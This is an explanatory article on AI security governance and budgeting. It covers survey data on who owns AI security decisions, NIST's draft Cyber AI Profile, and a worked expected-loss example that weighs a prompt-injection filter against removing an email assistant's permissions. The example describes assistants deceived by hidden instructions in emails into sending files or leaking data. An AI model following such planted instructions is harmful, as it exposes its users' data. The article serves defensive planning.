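Red teaming doesn't belong clearly to one column of the grid. Zeltser and Yu list prompt-injection testing under Detect, but it could equally go under Identify because a test finds weaknesses before anyone has attacked. The column matters less than who makes the repairs. The people who test the assistant often can't change it, so the repairs need their own owner.

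The AI Defense Matrix has no cell for content watermarking because a watermark protects readers, not the company's assets. The nearest entry covers a different problem, tracking which code an AI tool wrote. Legal staff are the natural owners because companies often apply watermarks to meet a legal duty with a deadline.

### Who is accountable in practice

In a survey published in September 2026, Zeltser and Yu asked who was primarily accountable for decisions about AI security. Zeltser reports that the chief information security officer or central security leadership had primary accountability at fewer than half of the respondents' organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not settled the matter.

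Respondents in that last group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose security chief was accountable. Zeltser thinks many of these organisations haven't made a deliberate decision about AI security. That is plausible, but the group is only about 40 people, one in eight of just over 300 respondents. The cause could also be something else, such as having only recently started to use AI, which would explain both the missing owner and the missing controls.

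A survey by Acuvity, an AI security company, gave a different result on who is in charge. Security Magazine reports that chief information officers led AI security at 29% of organisations, followed by chief data officers at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15% and security chiefs at 14.5%. The two surveys asked different questions of different people. Zeltser and Yu looked for people whose jobs include securing AI, who may be more likely to work where the security chief is in charge. Neither survey shows which arrangement works best.

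Zeltser advises companies to choose the most relevant cells and give each an owner, so that people don't neglect a cell by assuming someone else is responsible for it. The owner also needs the authority to weigh security against usefulness. If the product team decides alone, and its bonus depends on how many employees use the assistant, it has little reason to remove permissions. A security team that is blamed for every leak and gets no credit for useful work has the opposite bias. When the two teams disagree, someone senior enough to answer for both should decide.

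### Why NIST may stop ranking priorities

NIST has tried to provide an official order. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. IR 8596, as it is also known, is a preliminary draft from December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

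The draft gave every desired outcome in the framework a priority for each subject. A 1 meant high priority, a 2 moderate and a 3 "foundational". The last label was confusing because foundational outcomes were the least urgent of the three, but NIST did not mean they were unimportant.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a meeting in April, reports that the draft attracted more than 1,400 comments. Commenters found the ranking unclear. They asked how NIST had chosen the priorities, and what it meant when the same outcome had different priorities for different subjects. NIST considered clearer definitions, a fourth level for things to do before anything else, and a scale showing how much AI changes each task, but it preferred to drop the ranking.

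NIST gave several reasons:

- A hospital, a shop and a power company have different priorities.
- An organisation might also use another NIST profile that ranks the same outcomes differently.
- AI changes so fast that a ranking could soon be out of date.
- A security team might fail to get money for something it urgently needed because NIST had given it the lowest priority.

These are good reasons for a document meant for every kind of organisation. But dropping the ranking would make the profile less useful to a small company with no specialist, the kind of reader most likely to want somebody else's ranking. The company would still have the explanations of how AI changes each task, and could see where AI changes nothing. For example, NIST considers encrypting a model's weights no different from encrypting other stored data, so a company that already encrypts its stored data well needs no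 new project.

The final decision is still open. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "Super Intelligence" instead of AI and lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The latest version there is still the December 2025 draft.

### A worked budget

A company therefore has to work out its own order for these defences. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that encourages organisations to describe technology risks in terms, including financial ones, that let executives compare them with other risks. The expected-loss formula expresses a risk as an amount of money.

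All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a large company's email assistant receives 1,000 emails with hidden instructions in a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is:

1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000,000 a year

The company is considering three defences.

A filter costs $150,000 a year, including staff time and wrongly blocked emails. If it halves the success rate to 1%, it saves $500,000. But if attackers learn to get around it and the success rate climbs back to 1.8%, the filter saves only $100,000, less than it costs.

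Removing the assistant's riskiest permissions, such as sending files to outsiders, costs $300,000 a year because employees have to do those tasks themselves. It cuts the damage from each successful attack to $10,000, which saves $800,000, although the assistant can still be deceived.

A content watermark saves nothing here, though the company might still need one by law.

The table adds what the company spends or gives up to the loss that remains. The lowest total is best.

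| Choice | Cost of the defence | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Filter, attackers don't adapt | $150,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| Filter, attackers adapt | $150,000 | $900,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Fewer permissions | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Both, attackers don't adapt | $450,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 |
| Both, attackers adapt | $450,000 | $180,000 | $630,000 |

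Removing the permissions is the best choice. Once the company has done that, each attack the filter stops would have cost only $10,000, so the filter can save at most $100,000 and no longer pays for itself.

A company can easily miss this if it assesses each defence separately. The filter's saving of $500,000 and the $800,000 from removing the permissions add up to $1.3 million, more than the whole expected loss, because both figures count some of the same attacks. If the company had bought the filter first, removing the permissions would still have saved another $400,000 for $300,000, leaving it with both defences and a total of $550,000. To reach the best result, it would then have to cancel a filter that was a good purchase a year earlier, which few security teams like to do.

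The calculation also assumes that the filter stops the same share of attacks with or without the permissions. This assumption is fairly safe for these two defences, but less so for two filters, which may share weaknesses.

### What a red-team test is worth

Now suppose the company can't remove the permissions, perhaps because sending files to customers is the assistant's main job. The filter is then the only option, and the company thinks attackers are as likely to adapt to it as not. A red team could test this first by attacking the filter.

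The filter gains the company $350,000 after costs if attackers don't adapt and loses it $50,000 if they do. Without a test, the company should buy the filter, because the average is positive. With a test, it can buy the filter only when it works:

```
without a test: ½ × $350,000 + ½ × (−$50,000) = $150,000
with a test:    ½ × $350,000 + ½ × $0         = $175,000
```

Knowing the outcome is therefore worth $25,000. This is small next to a $1 million risk because the test has only a one-in-two chance of saving the company from a $50,000 mistake.

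Even this assumes that the test is always right. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and the red team reports that the filter fails. The filter still has a 20% chance of working, so buying it gains an average of 0.2 × $350,000 − 0.8 × $50,000, or $30,000. The company should buy the filter whatever the test shows, so the information is worth nothing. With these numbers, a test has to be right more than 87.5% of the time before a bad result should change the decision. A test that replays old attacks would probably do worse, because the filter could pass it whether or not it works.

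The repairs can be worth much more. If fixing a hole the testers found prevents just one successful attack a year, the company saves $50,000, twice the value of perfect information about the filter. A company that pays for a red team should therefore also budget for repairs.

### A limit on total spending

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of security spending in 2002. They asked how much a company should spend if each extra dollar reduces the chance of a successful attack by less than the previous dollar did. For the two families of functions they studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the company above, that limit would be about $368,000.

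One simple function from their first family shows why there is a limit. Suppose that spending z dollars a year reduces the company's expected loss to:

$1,000,000 ÷ (1 + z / 250,000)

| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $125,000 | $667,000 | $792,000 |
| $250,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| $500,000 | $333,000 | $833,000 |

The first $250,000 prevents $500,000 of losses, but the next $250,000 prevents only $167,000. The best amount to spend is $250,000, or 25% of the original expected loss. The 37% is only an upper limit. If it took $1 million or more to halve the loss under this kind of formula, the company should spend nothing.

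Several of the model's assumptions fit AI defences badly. In the model, spending changes the chance that an attack succeeds, but not the number of attacks or the damage, and attackers don't respond to the defence. The company can spend any amount, while real filters come at a fixed price. It also cares only about its average loss, so it would not pay extra to avoid a single ruinous one. The limit can fail even within the general model, as Jan Willemson showed in 2006 with functions that are consistent with Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but make it best to spend up to 50%.

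The limit is still a useful check on a sales pitch. If a vendor asks this company for $600,000 a year to protect against a $1 million loss, the company should ask for unusually good evidence. Buying both defences costs $450,000, which is over the limit, and the budget had already shown that the second would cost more than it saved. The two results agree partly by luck, because removing permissions reduces damage, which the model doesn't cover.

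### Which guesses change the ranking

One objection is that these numbers are guesses. The company doesn't know how many poisoned emails it receives, because it notices only some of them. A manager who wants a particular product can choose figures that favour it, and the arithmetic makes the choice look scientific.

The objection about precision is right, but a company that buys the filter first without doing any arithmetic is also guessing about attacks and damage, and nobody can check its guesses. Writing the numbers down can at least show which guesses matter. The table changes one number at a time, assumes that attackers don't adapt, and shows when the filter would become a better first choice than removing permissions.

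| Input | Value in the example | The filter is the better first choice if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 1,000 | Under 500 |
| Damage per success with all permissions | $50,000 | Under $35,000 |
| Damage per success with fewer permissions | $10,000 | Over $17,500 |
| Success rate with the filter | 1% | Under 0.7% |
| Cost of lost usefulness | $300,000 | Over $450,000 |

Removing permissions comes first whether the company faces 600 attacks a year or 6,000. Above 1,500, adding the filter afterwards would also pay for itself, if attackers didn't adapt. Below 300, neither defence is worth its cost.

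The cost of lost usefulness probably deserves the most attention, since it is easy to get wrong and fairly easy to measure. If 500 employees each lose 12 minutes a week for 50 weeks, and their time costs $60 an hour, the company loses $300,000. At 18 minutes a week it loses $450,000, and the two defences come out equal. The company could take the permissions away from 20 volunteers for a fortnight and measure how long the extra work takes them, which is cheaper than trying to count unnoticed attacks.

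Rare disasters are much harder to estimate. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 leaks the whole customer database and costs $20 million. With 20 successes a year, this would happen about once in 50 years but add $400,000 a year to the expected loss. No company can check such a low rate against its own records, and a small change in it can outweigh everything else in the budget.

The decision about the filter also depends on whether the assistant can still leak the database. If the company removed the permissions that made the leak possible, the remaining expected loss is $200,000. A filter that halves it saves $100,000 but costs $150,000, so the filter still doesn't pay. If the assistant can still leak the database some other way, the remaining expected loss is $600,000, and the same filter saves $300,000. The company can't find out how likely the disaster is, but it can check the assistant's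 settings to see whether the assistant can still reach the database.
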